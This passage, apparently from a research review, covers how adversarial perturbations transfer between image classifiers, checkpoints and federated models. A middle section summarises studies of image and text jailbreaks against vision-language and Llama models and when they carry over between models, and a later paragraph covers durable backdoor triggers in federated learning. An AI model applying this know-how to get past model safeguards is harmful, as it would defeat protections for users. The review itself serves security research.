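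These rates are low partly because the attack placed each perturbed image very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, which left almost no margin. The target's fragility also affected the rates. The MNIST perturbations fooled random forests, a quite different kind of classifier, 74% of the time.

Katzir and Elovici then compared two surrogates that differed only in their starting weights, using the same attack settings on both. Matching perturbations had the same outcome on a target in 80% of cases, but agreement fell to 27% after excluding the many perturbations that fooled no target. Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker cannot predict whether a given perturbation will work, which makes transfer attacks unattractive to anyone who cannot risk a failure. This conclusion is reasonable for perturbations with almost no margin, but less convincing for attackers who use their whole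 perturbation budget, and it matters little to those who can try again.

The experiment lacks a second group of targets that start from the same weights as the surrogate. Without it, the 8% and 36% measure transfer between models with different starting weights, but not the benefit of sharing them. Kim and colleagues also use different seeds as controls, but for clients in a federation. A study of adversarial training known as ATTA does so for successive versions of one model.

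Frankle and colleagues trained models suited to this test, with the same starting weights and data but different data orders. Comparing how well perturbations transfer between such models and between models with different starting weights would isolate the effect of the starting weights. Their barrier results suggest that this effect could be small for random starting weights and larger for partly trained ones, which are closer to the case of an established federation.

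### Image attacks on vision-language models

The evidence that a common origin matters is stronger for vision-language models, which answer questions about text and images. Many have three parts: a vision backbone that turns an image into numerical features, a connector that converts those features into input for the language model, and the language model itself. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) looked for images that would make such a model give useful answers to harmful requests. Unlike an ordinary adversarial perturbation, each image had to work for many requests and apparently did not have to stay close to an original photograph.

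The tests covered more than 40 models, and Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the answers were. In the tests with closely related models, the score on the attacked model was about 87.5%.

| Attacked model or models | Target | Result on the target |
|---|---|---|
| One model (30 tried in turn) | Other models | Little or no transfer |
| Eight models at once (three different sets) | Models outside the set | Little or no transfer |
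| One model | Same start, same data plus additional data | 40–60%, up from about 15% |
| One model | Same start, different training procedure | No transfer |
| A model after one pass through its data | The same model after three passes | About 40%, against a baseline of about 30% |
| Eight close relatives of the target | Target trained by the usual procedure | Close to the highest scores |
| Eight close relatives of the target | Target trained by the different procedure | No transfer |

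An attack on one model always succeeded against that model but failed on others, even those with the same vision backbone or language model. Attacking eight models together took about as many steps as attacking one, but it did not help against models outside the group unless they were closely related to models in it.

In the test with additional data, all four models started with the same backbone, language model and random connector weights. The attacked model was trained on one dataset, and the three targets were trained on that dataset plus one or two others. After we subtract the 15% baseline, between a third and three fifths of the attack's effect carried over to the targets. The models shared both their starting weights and much of their data, so this test cannot separate the effects of the two.

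The different training procedure first trained only the connector, with the language model fixed, and then trained both together. The attacked model had both parts trained together from the beginning. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the extra stage in effect gives the connector different starting weights for the joint training. On that reading, transfer failed because the models no longer had the same weights when joint training began. But the extra stage is also a change in procedure, so the result does not isolate the effect of the starting weights either. It does show that identical initial weights are not sufficient for transfer.

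Continued training of a single model also weakened the attack. The target was most vulnerable after 1.25 or 1.5 passes, less so after two, and least after three, when about a sixth of the effect above the baseline remained. One model was a later version of the other, with the same starting point, data and training procedure, so parameter drift alone can undo most of an attack.

Attacking several related models largely made up for this. The nine models in the final test differed from a common reference model in at most one respect: additional data, further training or the two-stage procedure. Transfer improved as the number of models attacked rose from one to two to eight, except against the two-stage model. In a federation, the global models from successive rounds are also closely related, so a departed client that had kept several could be a greater threat than one with a single old copy.

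### Why classifiers and vision-language models differ

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, co-written by Schaeffer, attributes the difference to where an attack acts. Changes to the input tend to transfer between models, while changes to the internal representation do not, as in the paper's example of a rotated internal representation. In a vision-language model, an image reaches the language model through a connector that differs from model to model. The paper argues that an altered image affects the language model more like a change to its internal representation than like a change to its text.

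Its best evidence comes from attacks that insert numerical vectors directly into a language model in place of words. These attacks hardly ever transferred between independently developed models, but they transferred consistently between 13 versions of one Llama 3 model: the original and checkpoints from fine-tuning it on three datasets. Many worked as well on the new version as on the one originally attacked. The average cosine similarity between two versions' internal representations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

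This shows fairly directly that a common ancestor can matter, but it does not isolate the effect of the starting weights, because independently developed models also differ in training data and design. For classifiers, the same paper found that changes to the input transferred even without a common ancestor.

Two further results support the explanation for images. Text attacks transferred between vision-language models, with success rates on new models ranging from 0% to 100%. Success was apparently higher when the language model came from the same family. Attacks on the connector's output features also transferred, although attacks on the whole image had not. The mismatch therefore seems to arise before the language model processes the image, most likely in the connector.

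But all these models can take the same images as input. By the paper's mathematics, two models that responded identically to every image would be vulnerable to the same images. So the failures must mean that the models respond differently to unusual images, even if they give similar answers about ordinary ones. It is unclear why image classifiers do not diverge in the same way.

Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that images may give an attacker too much freedom. A 512 by 512 pixel image has 786,432 values to adjust, while the text attacks they compare it with have about 20 words or word fragments. With so many values, the search can easily find an image that exploits one particular model. This may contribute, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and perturbations of such images often transfer.

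The goals also differ, because most classifier studies count any wrong label as a success, while a jailbreak must produce a particular kind of answer to many requests. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, the attack aimed at a particular wrong class transferred worst. However, text jailbreaks have the same demanding goal and do transfer, so the difficulty of the goal probably matters less than how the image enters the model.

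Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible, and a better attack might find them. Most of the models in both papers attach a vision backbone to an existing language model, so the results may not apply to systems trained on images and text together from the start. The classifier results are a better guide for a federation that trains an ordinary image classifier, and they give little reason to expect that starting from different weights would protect the global model.

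### Weaknesses inherited from a pretrained model

Training often starts from a public pretrained backbone. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 image classifiers from 21 families of such backbones. They used four datasets and four forms of fine-tuning, adding either one or three new final layers and updating either those layers alone or all the weights. They then made about 20,000 comparisons between surrogates and targets with the same backbone.

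The surrogate was least effective when its training had updated different weights from the target's. Using a different dataset mattered less, and having a different number of final layers mattered least. When the target's backbone had been kept fixed, attacks from surrogates succeeded almost as often as white-box attacks, as expected, since most of the target's weights were identical to the public ones. These attacks were much weaker when all of the target's weights had been updated.

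Arakelyan and colleagues also tried an attack that used only the public backbone, without the target's final layers or training data. It changed an image to move its backbone features away from those of the original. On average, this attack was nearly as successful as a white-box attack and did better than attacks made on almost all the fine-tuned surrogates. They report that it remained effective whether or not the target had updated its backbone.

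It also beat a black-box attack that queried the target, but that attack was limited to ten queries per image. The researchers say such methods usually need between 1,000 and 100,000. The comparison therefore shows that the backbone is useful to an attacker who can make only a few queries, but it doesn't test whether the backbone is better than extensive querying.

In a further test, the attacker knew everything about the target's fine-tuning except the resulting weights. Arakelyan and colleagues trained surrogates and targets that differed only in batch size, the number of images per training step. Attacks from the backbone alone were, on average, at least as successful as attacks from these surrogates. Since the surrogates had started from the same backbone, fine-tuning them apparently added little to the effect of the shared start. The test did not compare a shared start with a different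 one.

None of the 20,000 comparisons paired models with different backbones, so the study cannot measure the benefit of sharing one. Its error rates also include mistakes the target would have made without the perturbation. For models built on backbones trained to colour black-and-white photographs, the average error was 88–90% on CIFAR-10 and 98–99% on CIFAR-100, close to the 90% and 99% expected from random guessing. These figures could reflect a strong attack, a poor classifier or both. The comparison with white-box attacks is more reliable because both attacks are tested on the same target, so its ordinary mistakes count equally in each.

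The pretraining comparison in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* mostly paired detectors with different backbones, so it does not fill this gap. For language models, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that jailbreak prompts made on a pretrained model worked better on models fine-tuned from it than prompts made on unrelated pretrained models did.

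If a federation starts from public weights, outsiders can start from the same weights as its clients. When the clients train only new final layers, an outsider already has most of the global model, so keeping the rest secret offers little protection. Training all the weights moves the global model away from the public version, but Arakelyan and colleagues' backbone attack suggests that this may not remove the inherited weaknesses.

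## Training runs followed over time: perturbations tried on later versions

A departed client's copy and the later global model share their starting weights and much of their training data, so they differ mainly by parameter drift. In Schaeffer and colleagues' vision-language test, two more passes through the training data removed about five sixths of an attack's effect. For image classifiers, the reduction ranges from almost nothing after three passes to most of the effect after a few large updates.

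### From one epoch to the next

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured transfer between versions of one classifier up to three epochs (passes through the training data) apart. They adversarially trained one target model on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10. For each target, they saved the model at the end of each of the three preceding epochs and, for comparison, trained three more models in the same way from different random seeds. They used each of the six surrogates to perturb images, then tested those images on the target.

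One score compares the number of perturbed images that the target gets wrong with the number that the surrogate gets wrong. The other compares the two models' losses on those images. (The paper prints both ratios upside down, which would make a higher score mean worse transfer.) All three earlier versions scored above 0.93 on both measures, higher than the models from other seeds.

The error score includes ordinary mistakes, but these make little difference here. Zheng and colleagues used ten-step PGD to train a CIFAR-10 classifier that misclassified 12.5% of clean images and 52.9% of images perturbed to fool it. If the surrogate and target both had these error rates, a perturbation that had no effect on the target would still score 0.24. At a score of 0.93, about 91% of the errors that the attack adds on the surrogate also appear on the target.

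Two features of the test probably favoured transfer. The surrogates and targets were both adversarially trained, which tends to help transfer. The CIFAR-10 training schedule cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a hundredth of its initial value for the last five of 40 epochs. If the target was the finished model, it differed very little from the earlier versions.

In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues took the perturbation from the previous epoch and added one gradient step on the current model at every epoch. On CIFAR-10, ten epochs raised the final model's loss as much as 12 PGD steps on the final model alone. On MNIST, 40 epochs matched 35 steps. A step on an earlier version was therefore roughly as effective as a step on the final one. The experiment doesn't show that a perturbation stays effective for 40 epochs without updates, because each epoch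 added a new step.

Zheng and colleagues sped up adversarial training by carrying perturbations over from one epoch to the next. With one new attack step per epoch, their CIFAR-10 classifier reached 50.96% accuracy under 20-step PGD after 134 minutes of training. The usual method, with ten new steps each time, reached 47.07% after 2,027 minutes. The carried perturbations must have stayed fairly strong, even though training kept adjusting the weights to resist them.

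Reusing perturbations worked less well when the images had shifted or flipped. Training on CIFAR-10 randomly flips images and shifts them by a few pixels, so a stored perturbation may no longer line up with its image. Without a correction for this, accuracy under attack dropped from 50.96% to 42.55%. An old perturbation can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the model's weights, such as a change in how a service crops its images.

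Later methods also reuse old perturbations to speed up adversarial training. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) and *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) start one-step attacks from perturbations stored during the previous batch, the previous epoch or all earlier epochs. Because the previous batch contains different images, its perturbations are only a starting point for a new attack and do not have to fool the later model on their own.

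### Early training and the learning rate

Weights change fastest at the start of training. According to Zheng and colleagues, this makes early perturbations mostly useless for later epochs, so they discard the stored perturbations every ten epochs on CIFAR-10, though never on MNIST. Their ablations do not test this resetting, so the size of the problem is unclear.

Fast change can also make two models' perturbations more similar. In one of BenShmuel's pairs of independently initialised networks, the average angle between the two networks' perturbations of the same image fell from nearly 90 degrees to under 40 after a single training step. BenShmuel attributes this to the first updates to the input layer, which point in similar directions for all units in both networks, so one large step can make both networks sensitive to similar changes in the image.

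However, BenShmuel records an angle of 140 degrees as 40, so some of the "aligned" perturbations may point in nearly opposite directions. In that case, an attack on one network would help the other classify the image correctly. The experiment also compares two networks at the same step and does not follow a perturbation from an early version to a later one.

A partly trained model can be a better surrogate than a finished one. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, saved their surrogates after every epoch and used the saved versions to attack separately trained targets. The table gives the targets' adversarial accuracy under a multi-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

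| Dataset | Surrogate → target | Best partly trained surrogate | Fully trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 → ResNet18 | 2.23% | 15.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 → GoogLeNet | 5.62% | 26.64% |
| ImageNet | ResNet18 → ResNet18 | 2.06% | 4.43% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet121 → ResNet18 | 5.31% | 17.08% |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 → ResNet18 | 21.07% | 20.93% |

Miller and Vosoughi chose the best partly trained version by its results, which makes it look somewhat better than it is. However, the same epoch was best against every target for all but one of their attacks, so an attacker could find it without access to the target. Among the surrogates, only MobileNetV2 benefited little or not at all from stopping early.

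They also made perturbations on every third version of one ResNet18 and tested them on every third version of another. The best surrogates for almost every version of the target came from epochs 20 to 40, which suggests that transfer doesn't depend on the two models being equally far through training. If it did, the best surrogate for a target at epoch 80 would be near epoch 80.

Epochs 20 to 40 surround the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 30. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, tested whether the cut caused the peak in transfer. They trained five surrogates on CIFAR-10 and divided the learning rate by ten at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. Transfer peaked just after the cut in every case, although the peak at epoch 25 was smaller. With a constant learning rate, transfer levelled off without a peak. The timing of the cut therefore explains the timing of the peak better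 than the number of epochs does.

Gubri and colleagues chose the stopping point using images and target models separate from those in the final evaluation, so the choice did not inflate their results. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, stopping the surrogate's training early raised the average success rate against ten targets from 56.06% to 70.16% on CIFAR-10, but only from 17.81% to 19.97% on ImageNet.

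Gubri and colleagues found the same rise and fall in transfer for surrogates trained on mostly robust features and for surrogates trained on mostly fragile ones. This counts against the common explanation that networks learn robust features first and fragile ones later. The researchers point instead to sharpness, which is how steeply the training loss rises when the weights move slightly. Sharpness dropped when the learning rate did, then rose gradually as transfer worsened. Training that directly penalised sharpness raised success to 85.50% on CIFAR-10 and 48.75% on ImageNet, so sharpness and transfer probably didn't just happen to change at the same time.

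Miller and Vosoughi measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the input and found it was lower in the best surrogates than in the fully trained ones. Curvature, gradient alignment and the surrogate's architecture together accounted for 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy under attack. Alignment often stayed high late in training while transfer declined, so alignment alone could not explain the decline.

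Both studies attacked models from separate training runs. A departed client's copy comes from the target's own run, where older versions usually differ more from the current one. An older copy might therefore be a better surrogate in general but a worse match for this target, and neither study measured the two effects together. Miller and Vosoughi also found no advantage for partly trained surrogates among adversarially trained models, so the advantage may not appear in a federation that uses adversarial training.

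### Updates that add new classes

Class-incremental learning, in which a model learns new classes in stages, is a more direct test of old perturbations. In *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker the first version of a classifier, trained on ten classes, then added 90 more classes in nine updates. The attacker had to find one perturbation that would make the classifier assign any image to a chosen class from the first ten. They tested this perturbation, unchanged, on all ten versions. The perturbation budget was 32/255, four times the common limit of 8/255.

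The table shows results on CIFAR-100 for five of the nine ways of updating the model that were compared. Success is averaged over the ten versions and ten choices of target class. The standard attack uses only the first version's gradients.

| How the model learns new classes | Clean accuracy | Success of standard attack | Success of Liu and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the new classes only | 26.23% | 7.29% | 9.38% |
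| Replay (also retrains on stored old images) | 58.38% | 13.41% | 37.56% |
| iCaRL (also imitates the previous version) | 62.85% | 17.94% | 36.49% |
| DER (expands the network) | 70.90% | 36.85% | 63.07% |
| PodNet (also imitates the previous version) | 55.65% | 44.17% | 85.30% |
| Average of all nine methods | 59.61% | 21.64% | 50.07% |

The averages include the version on which the attacker made the perturbation. If the standard attack always succeeded on that version, its average of 21.64% means it succeeded only about 13% of the time on the nine later ones. Liu and colleagues also plot success rate against the number of classes learned. In one plot, the success rate of an attack designed to transfer between models stayed above 20% for at most 30 added classes, or three updates.

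Plain fine-tuning makes the model forget its old classes. A model that has forgotten the attacker's target class will rarely predict it, so the low success rates in the first row do not show that the model is safer. PodNet, which trains each new version to behave like the last, preserved the perturbations best, with success rates of 44.17% on CIFAR-100 and 68.02% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. iCaRL also trains the new version to imitate the old one but did much worse on both datasets, so imitation does not guarantee that perturbations will keep working. The FedProx penalty is loosely similar in that it keeps new weights near old ones, but Liu and colleagues did not test federated training.

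Their own attack lasted longer because it relied less on the details of the first version. It used CLIP, a public model trained on images and their captions, to push each image towards general visual features of the target class. This raised the average success rate from 21.64% to 50.07% on CIFAR-100 and from 20.84% to 29.71% on ImageNet-100.

A larger budget also increased success. When the target class was "skyscraper", average success was 54.15% at 16/255, 68.48% at 24/255 and 77.37% at 32/255. The second increase added less than the first, as in the linear example. Skyscraper was an unusually easy target. For "cloud", success averaged only 18.22% even at the largest budget.

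A federation usually keeps the same classes from one round to the next, and many attackers need only some wrong answer. Liu and colleagues left out such untargeted attacks on the grounds that a large enough perturbation still misleads the updated model. Their success rates therefore probably underestimate how often an ordinary attack on a federated classifier would succeed, although their large perturbation budget raises those rates.

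### Updates that replace the model

An operator can also retrain the model from new random weights. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers a related defence, in which the operator publishes a retrained copy of the detector and keeps the deployed version secret, so the attacker's model differs from the target in its random seed. Attacks made on the copy were less successful against the deployed model than attacks made directly on it, but they remained effective. When the attacker trained several models and attacked them together, the success rate approached that of a direct attack.

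The defence in *Morphence-2.0* (2022) replaces its models much more often. It uses a pool of ten models and, in the main experiments, renews the pool after every 1,000 queries. It creates each model by adding random noise to a base model's weights and then retraining on altered images, such as shifted or rotated ones. The designers altered the images because they expected that models retrained on the original data, despite their different weights, would be too similar to the base model to prevent transfer.

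Replacing a model can also create weaknesses. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) studied seven robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Whenever a more robust classifier replaced a less robust one, about 2% to 6% of test images became newly vulnerable.

In one of these updates, the share of vulnerable images fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, even though 6.30% of images became newly vulnerable. So 7.20% of images must have become safe, and about 83% of the previously vulnerable images must have remained vulnerable.

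Angioni and colleagues describe this as previously harmless perturbations becoming effective, but they computed new perturbations for each model. Their figures show which images an attacker could exploit before and after the update, but not whether any particular perturbation started or stopped working.

Further training without perturbed inputs reduced robustness far more. In one case, Angioni and colleagues fine-tuned the replacement model on clean images to preserve the old model's correct answers. Its error on clean images fell from 12.89% to 5.35%, but its error under attack rose from 40.65% to 84.05%. A later version can be much easier to attack than an attacker's earlier copy. This might happen in a federation that begins with adversarial training and then drops it to save computation.

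### Perturbations carried across federated rounds

Darzi, Dubost and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Medical Federated Learning*, tested the reuse of perturbations in a federation of three hospital-like clients with different data. The attacking client trains honestly but also stores a perturbation for each image it wants to attack. During the last five or ten of the 50 rounds, it updates these perturbations on each new global model. After training, it uses them as the starting point for an attack on its own model and tries the resulting perturbations on the other clients' models.

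The table compares perturbations stored over ten rounds, plus one PGD step, with PGD from a random start. Success is averaged over all three clients.

| Images | Clean accuracy | Stored perturbation + 1 step | 20-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma (brain scans) | 84.12% | 63.92% | 27.52% | 32.99% |
| Glioma (brain scans) | 61.84% | 70.55% | 51.83% | 63.77% |
| Lymph node tissue | 77.01% | 90.92% | 60.98% | 82.27% |

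The stored perturbations outperformed ordinary PGD on all three datasets, but the comparison put PGD at a disadvantage. The budget was 0.05 per pixel and each PGD step was 0.001, so 40 steps could move a pixel at most 0.04 from its random starting point. If the starting points were spread evenly across the budget and the gradient kept the same sign, the average pixel would be 0.032 from its original value in the harmful direction after 40 steps, and only 0.018 after 20. PGD was still improving between 20 and 40 steps on every dataset, as one would expect if it had not used its whole budget.

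The client had many more chances to build up the stored perturbations. If it updated them once per local epoch, as the paper seems to suggest, it made 200 updates over ten rounds of 20 epochs each. The final attack was about 31 times faster than 40-step PGD, but that figure appears to exclude the computation done during training. Darzi and colleagues found that PGD worked best with a larger step of 0.005, and that stored perturbations still helped at that setting. Some of the advantage is therefore probably real, but it is smaller than the table suggests.

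The averages also include the attacker's own model, which is not a test of transfer. An average of 63.92% could mean that the attack fooled the attacker's model every time and the other two only 46% of the time. Darzi and colleagues also count any change of answer as a success, even from wrong to right. This matters most for the glioma images, where the models were wrong on 38% of clean inputs.

They also report how often perturbations that fooled the attacker's model also fooled the other models, which is closer to a transfer rate. With 40-step PGD, starting from the stored perturbations raised this rate from 83.73% to 84.16% on meningioma, from 74.89% to 82.32% on glioma and from 79.86% to 86.93% on lymph node tissue. With a one-step attack, the rate rose on glioma but fell on the other two datasets, including a drop of 4.7 percentage points on lymph node tissue.

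The 31-point lead on meningioma thus shrinks to less than half a point, which suggests that the stored perturbations mainly helped the attacker fool its own model on more images. These perturbations transferred at about the same rate, so the other clients' models would also make more errors in total.

Storing perturbations over ten rounds was better than storing them over five in only three of six comparisons. In both cases, the client kept updating the perturbations until training ended. If the client had stopped updating them at round 40 and attacked the round-50 model, the experiment would have measured how well a perturbation works after ten more rounds of training.

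Research on backdoor attacks also measures durability across rounds, but in a different sense. In these attacks, compromised clients send poisoned updates that train the global model to give a chosen answer whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called a trigger. *A3FL* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) calls a backdoor durable if it still works after those clients stop sending poisoned updates, and designs triggers to survive even if the server trains the model to ignore them. Because the attacker has changed the model itself, a durable backdoor is no evidence that an ordinary perturbation would last as long. Without that influence on training, triggers may be short-lived. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that honest clients' updates more easily dilute a trigger that works like an adversarial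 perturbation.

### Elapsed rounds, learning rate and drift as predictors

None of these studies plots attack success against the number of federated rounds since the attacker copied the model. Liu and colleagues come closest, but they plot it against the number of new classes. Zheng and colleagues tested unchanged perturbations over at most three epochs, and Darzi and colleagues kept updating theirs.

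The number of rounds would be a poor predictor by itself, because the possible drift depends on the number and size of the training steps. Zheng and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models for 30 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, five at 0.01 and five at 0.001. If the gradients had the same length throughout, the last ten epochs would account for only 2% of the total possible drift. The possible drift between a copy from epoch 30 and a target from epoch 40 would then be 18 times smaller than between a copy from epoch 10 and a target from epoch 20, although both pairs are ten epochs apart.

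However, a low learning rate is not a reliable sign that perturbations will keep working on later versions. Gubri and colleagues found that sharpness and transfer to other models changed abruptly just after a cut in the learning rate made the steps ten times smaller. Evidently, a small change in the weights can change a model's behaviour substantially. The learning rate is therefore more useful as a limit on how far the weights move than as a measure of how similar two versions are. The stage of training matters largely because the learning rate and the gradients change during training.

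Measured drift reflects how far the weights actually moved, but Zheng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both attribute lost transfer to drift without comparing transfer success with the distance between the weights. Distance also ignores the direction of the drift. The change in the target's loss on the perturbed inputs is probably a better guide. An attacker can't measure this without access to the target, but an operator who has saved the global model from each round can.

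The operator could use each saved model to perturb images and then test those images on all the later models, with models trained from other seeds as a control. Repeating the test with a constant learning rate would help separate the effect of elapsed rounds from that of a shrinking learning rate. The results would apply to a client that left the training and kept its copy of the model unchanged, but not to one that went on tuning its copy on its own data.

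## Simulated federations: surrogates trained on some clients' data

A client that cannot read the global model's weights still has its own training data. Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, simulated a group of clients that take part honestly in training, then pool their data and train a separate surrogate on it. Because these clients send only honest updates, the server has nothing to detect during training. The 2024 journal version, which adds "Towards" to the title, also includes tests on ImageNet200, a larger set of photographs.

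The researchers divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 at random among 100 clients, 500 to each. In each round, a client training a ResNet50 made five passes through its images in batches of 50, or 50 gradient steps. The researchers also tested a small convolutional network (CNN) from the original FedAvg experiments, with one pass per round. Unless stated otherwise, the surrogates came from ordinary central training, and the attack was ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

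### Federated and centrally trained surrogates

In the main comparison, every surrogate and target trained on the full training set. Training stopped when clean accuracy reached 90% for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, 75% for the CNN and 55% for ResNet50 on ImageNet200. The table gives the transfer rates.

| Surrogate → target | ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | CNN, CIFAR-10 | ResNet50, ImageNet200 |
|---|---|---|---|
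| Central → federated | 71.94% | 56.59% | 54.00% |
| Central → central | 91.48% | 68.19% | 83.13% |
| Federated → central | 97.67% | 71.84% | 86.74% |
| Federated → federated | 99.83% | 76.32% | 95.60% |

Perturbations from centrally trained surrogates transferred less well to federated models than to centrally trained models. Even so, the federated ResNet50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 90% on clean images to 24.28% on the perturbed ones.

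In all three tests, perturbations from the federated surrogate transferred better than those from the centrally trained one, even when the target was centrally trained. Li and colleagues conclude that perturbations transfer better between models trained by the same method, but this holds only when comparing targets for a given surrogate, not surrogates for a given target. Federated training seems to produce better surrogates in general, with an added benefit when the target is federated too. On CIFAR-10, switching from a central to a federated surrogate added 28 percentage points against the federated ResNet50 and six against the centrally trained one.

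The training settings also differed: the federated clients used a learning rate of 0.1 without momentum, while central training used a learning rate of 0.01 with momentum of 0.9. Momentum carries past gradients forward, and at 0.9 it makes the long-run step about ten times the learning rate, so the two methods had similar long-run steps. The settings could still account for some of the differences in the table.

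The 99.83% transfer rate is close to the 100% that an attacker would get, by definition, by using the target itself as the surrogate. One possible reason is that the two federated models began from the same random weights, though the paper does not state whether they did. If they did, the figure overstates the threat, because an attacker with only data would not know the federation's starting weights. A shared random start is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Frankle and colleagues found that it does not keep larger networks matched. Repeating the test with different random seeds for the two models would settle whether a shared start raised the figure.

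### How much data the attacker needs

An attacker normally has only a small part of the training data. The next table shows transfer rates against the federated ResNet50 when the surrogate trains on data from a few of the 100 clients. The improved surrogates start from weights pretrained on ImageNet and train on automatically altered copies of the clients' images (augmentation).

| Clients in the attack | Training images | Plain surrogate, PGD | Improved surrogate, PGD | AutoAttack |
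|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | about 3% | 36% | – |
| 2 | 1,000 | about 3% | 48% | – |
| 3 | 1,500 | – | – | over 80% |
| 5 | 2,500 | – | 70% | – |
| 7 | 3,500 | – | about 80% | – |
| 10 | 5,000 | 58% | over 80% | 85% |
| 20 | 10,000 | about 90% | – | – |
| 30 | 15,000 | 84% | – | – |
| 100 | 50,000 | 69–72% | – | – |

The last row gives a range because the paper reports both 68.94% and 71.94% for what appears to be the same test. Differences of a few points elsewhere in the table may therefore mean little.

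In the abstract of the journal version, Li and colleagues report their highest attack rate as over 80%, using "only 3% of the client's data". The 3% refers to all the images of three clients out of 100, not to 3% of one client's images, which would be 15 images. The result also depends on AutoAttack, apparently combined with an improved surrogate. With PGD and plain surrogates trained on one or two clients' data, the transfer rate was only about 3%. The paper reports higher rates than the abstract does, reaching 85% for AutoAttack with ten clients and about 90% for a plain surrogate with 20. The preprint's introduction makes a more modest claim for AutoAttack, giving 81% for five clients and 85% for seven.

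These rates exclude every image that the surrogate misclassified before the attack. A surrogate trained on 500 images will misclassify many, so a 36% transfer rate does not mean that one client can make the global model fail on 36% of all images.

Pretraining and augmentation help because they make up for missing data. Anyone can download ImageNet weights, so it is unclear how much of the 36% comes from the client's own images. The natural control would be a surrogate trained by an outsider with the same pretrained weights and 500 similar images.

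Tests with fewer clients suggest that the number of images matters more than the number of clients. In a federation of ten, surrogates trained on one client's data reached a transfer rate of over 60%, and those trained on two clients' data reached 90%. In a federation of 30, data from three clients gave over 70% and data from five gave 90%. Transfer rates were broadly similar for one client in ten, three in 30 and ten in 100, which would each total 5,000 images if clients had equal shares. On the same assumption, the rates of about 90% came from 8,000 to 10,000 images in each federation.

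The researchers also compared their attacker with an outsider who sends images to the target and trains a surrogate on the answers. The outsider did slightly better than the plain attack, but needed 500 queries to match one client's data, and a service might charge for or notice that many. When the clients trained their surrogate by federated learning, they beat the outsider at every data size. That comparison favours the clients, because the outsider could use federated learning too.

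### Why more data can make a surrogate worse

The plain ResNet50 surrogate had its highest transfer rate when trained on data from about 20 of the 100 clients, and a lower one when trained on all the data. The CNN's transfer rate instead rose from about 50% with 20 clients to 56.59% with all 100.

Li and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to two effects. A surrogate trained on few images is inaccurate, and its decision boundary differs a lot from the target's. More data brings the boundaries closer until the surrogate is about as accurate as the target. After that, the main difference between them is that the surrogate was trained centrally and the target in a federation.

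To test this, they divided the attackers' data among simulated clients and trained the surrogate by federated learning. It did only slightly better than the central surrogate when the attackers had little data, but its transfer rate kept rising and eventually reached 99%. Over four repetitions, surrogates that used a different division of images among clients did about as well as those that used the original one (p = 0.393), so the attackers did not need to reproduce it.

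The result confirms that the training method matters, but a constant difference between methods would make the transfer rate level off rather than fall. Either the difference grows as the surrogate gets more data, or something else also changes. One candidate is the length of training, which depends on the stopping rule. A surrogate trained on 10,000 images may never reach 90% accuracy and so train to the end of its schedule, while one trained on all 50,000 images stops early.

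### Similar data, other stages and old checkpoints

Surrogates trained on new images from the same distribution did worse than those trained on the clients' actual images. Li and colleagues infer that taking part in training gives the attacker an advantage that collecting similar data would not. The result agrees with most of the evidence on overlapping training data, although Richards and colleagues found the opposite trend on CIFAR-10, the dataset used here.

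Surrogates trained on CIFAR-100, whose classes differ from those of CIFAR-10, were ineffective. This test is harder to interpret because the transfer rate counts only images that the surrogate first classified correctly, and a model with only the CIFAR-100 classes cannot correctly label a CIFAR-10 image. The researchers must have adapted either the model or the measure.

The attack followed a similar pattern when they aimed it at the global model at different stages of training, and when the surrogate was a ResNet50 and the target a VGG16 or the reverse. They present the first test as a simulation of clients that take part in only some of the training, but attacking an earlier model doesn't reproduce what may happen after a client leaves. The global model continues to train without that client's images and may come to depend on them less.

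The same paper also tested saved checkpoints in place of surrogates trained on data. The target's training stopped at about epoch 75. Perturbations made on its checkpoint from epoch 60 transferred at 94.66%, those from epoch 40 at 91.45% and those from epoch 20 at 89.98%. The epoch 20 checkpoint, from about a quarter of the way through training, was thus roughly as useful as the best plain surrogate, and its transfer rate was less than five percentage points below that of the epoch 60 checkpoint.

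The paper describes the checkpoints in this test as coming from federated training, but a figure listed alongside them casts doubt on that. It is a "white-box" transfer rate of 91.48%, although a true white-box attack would score 100% by definition, and it is the same as the central-to-central rate in the main comparison. If the checkpoints also came from a central run, they would be evidence about ordinary training and not about old global models.

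### More clients, uneven data and averaging

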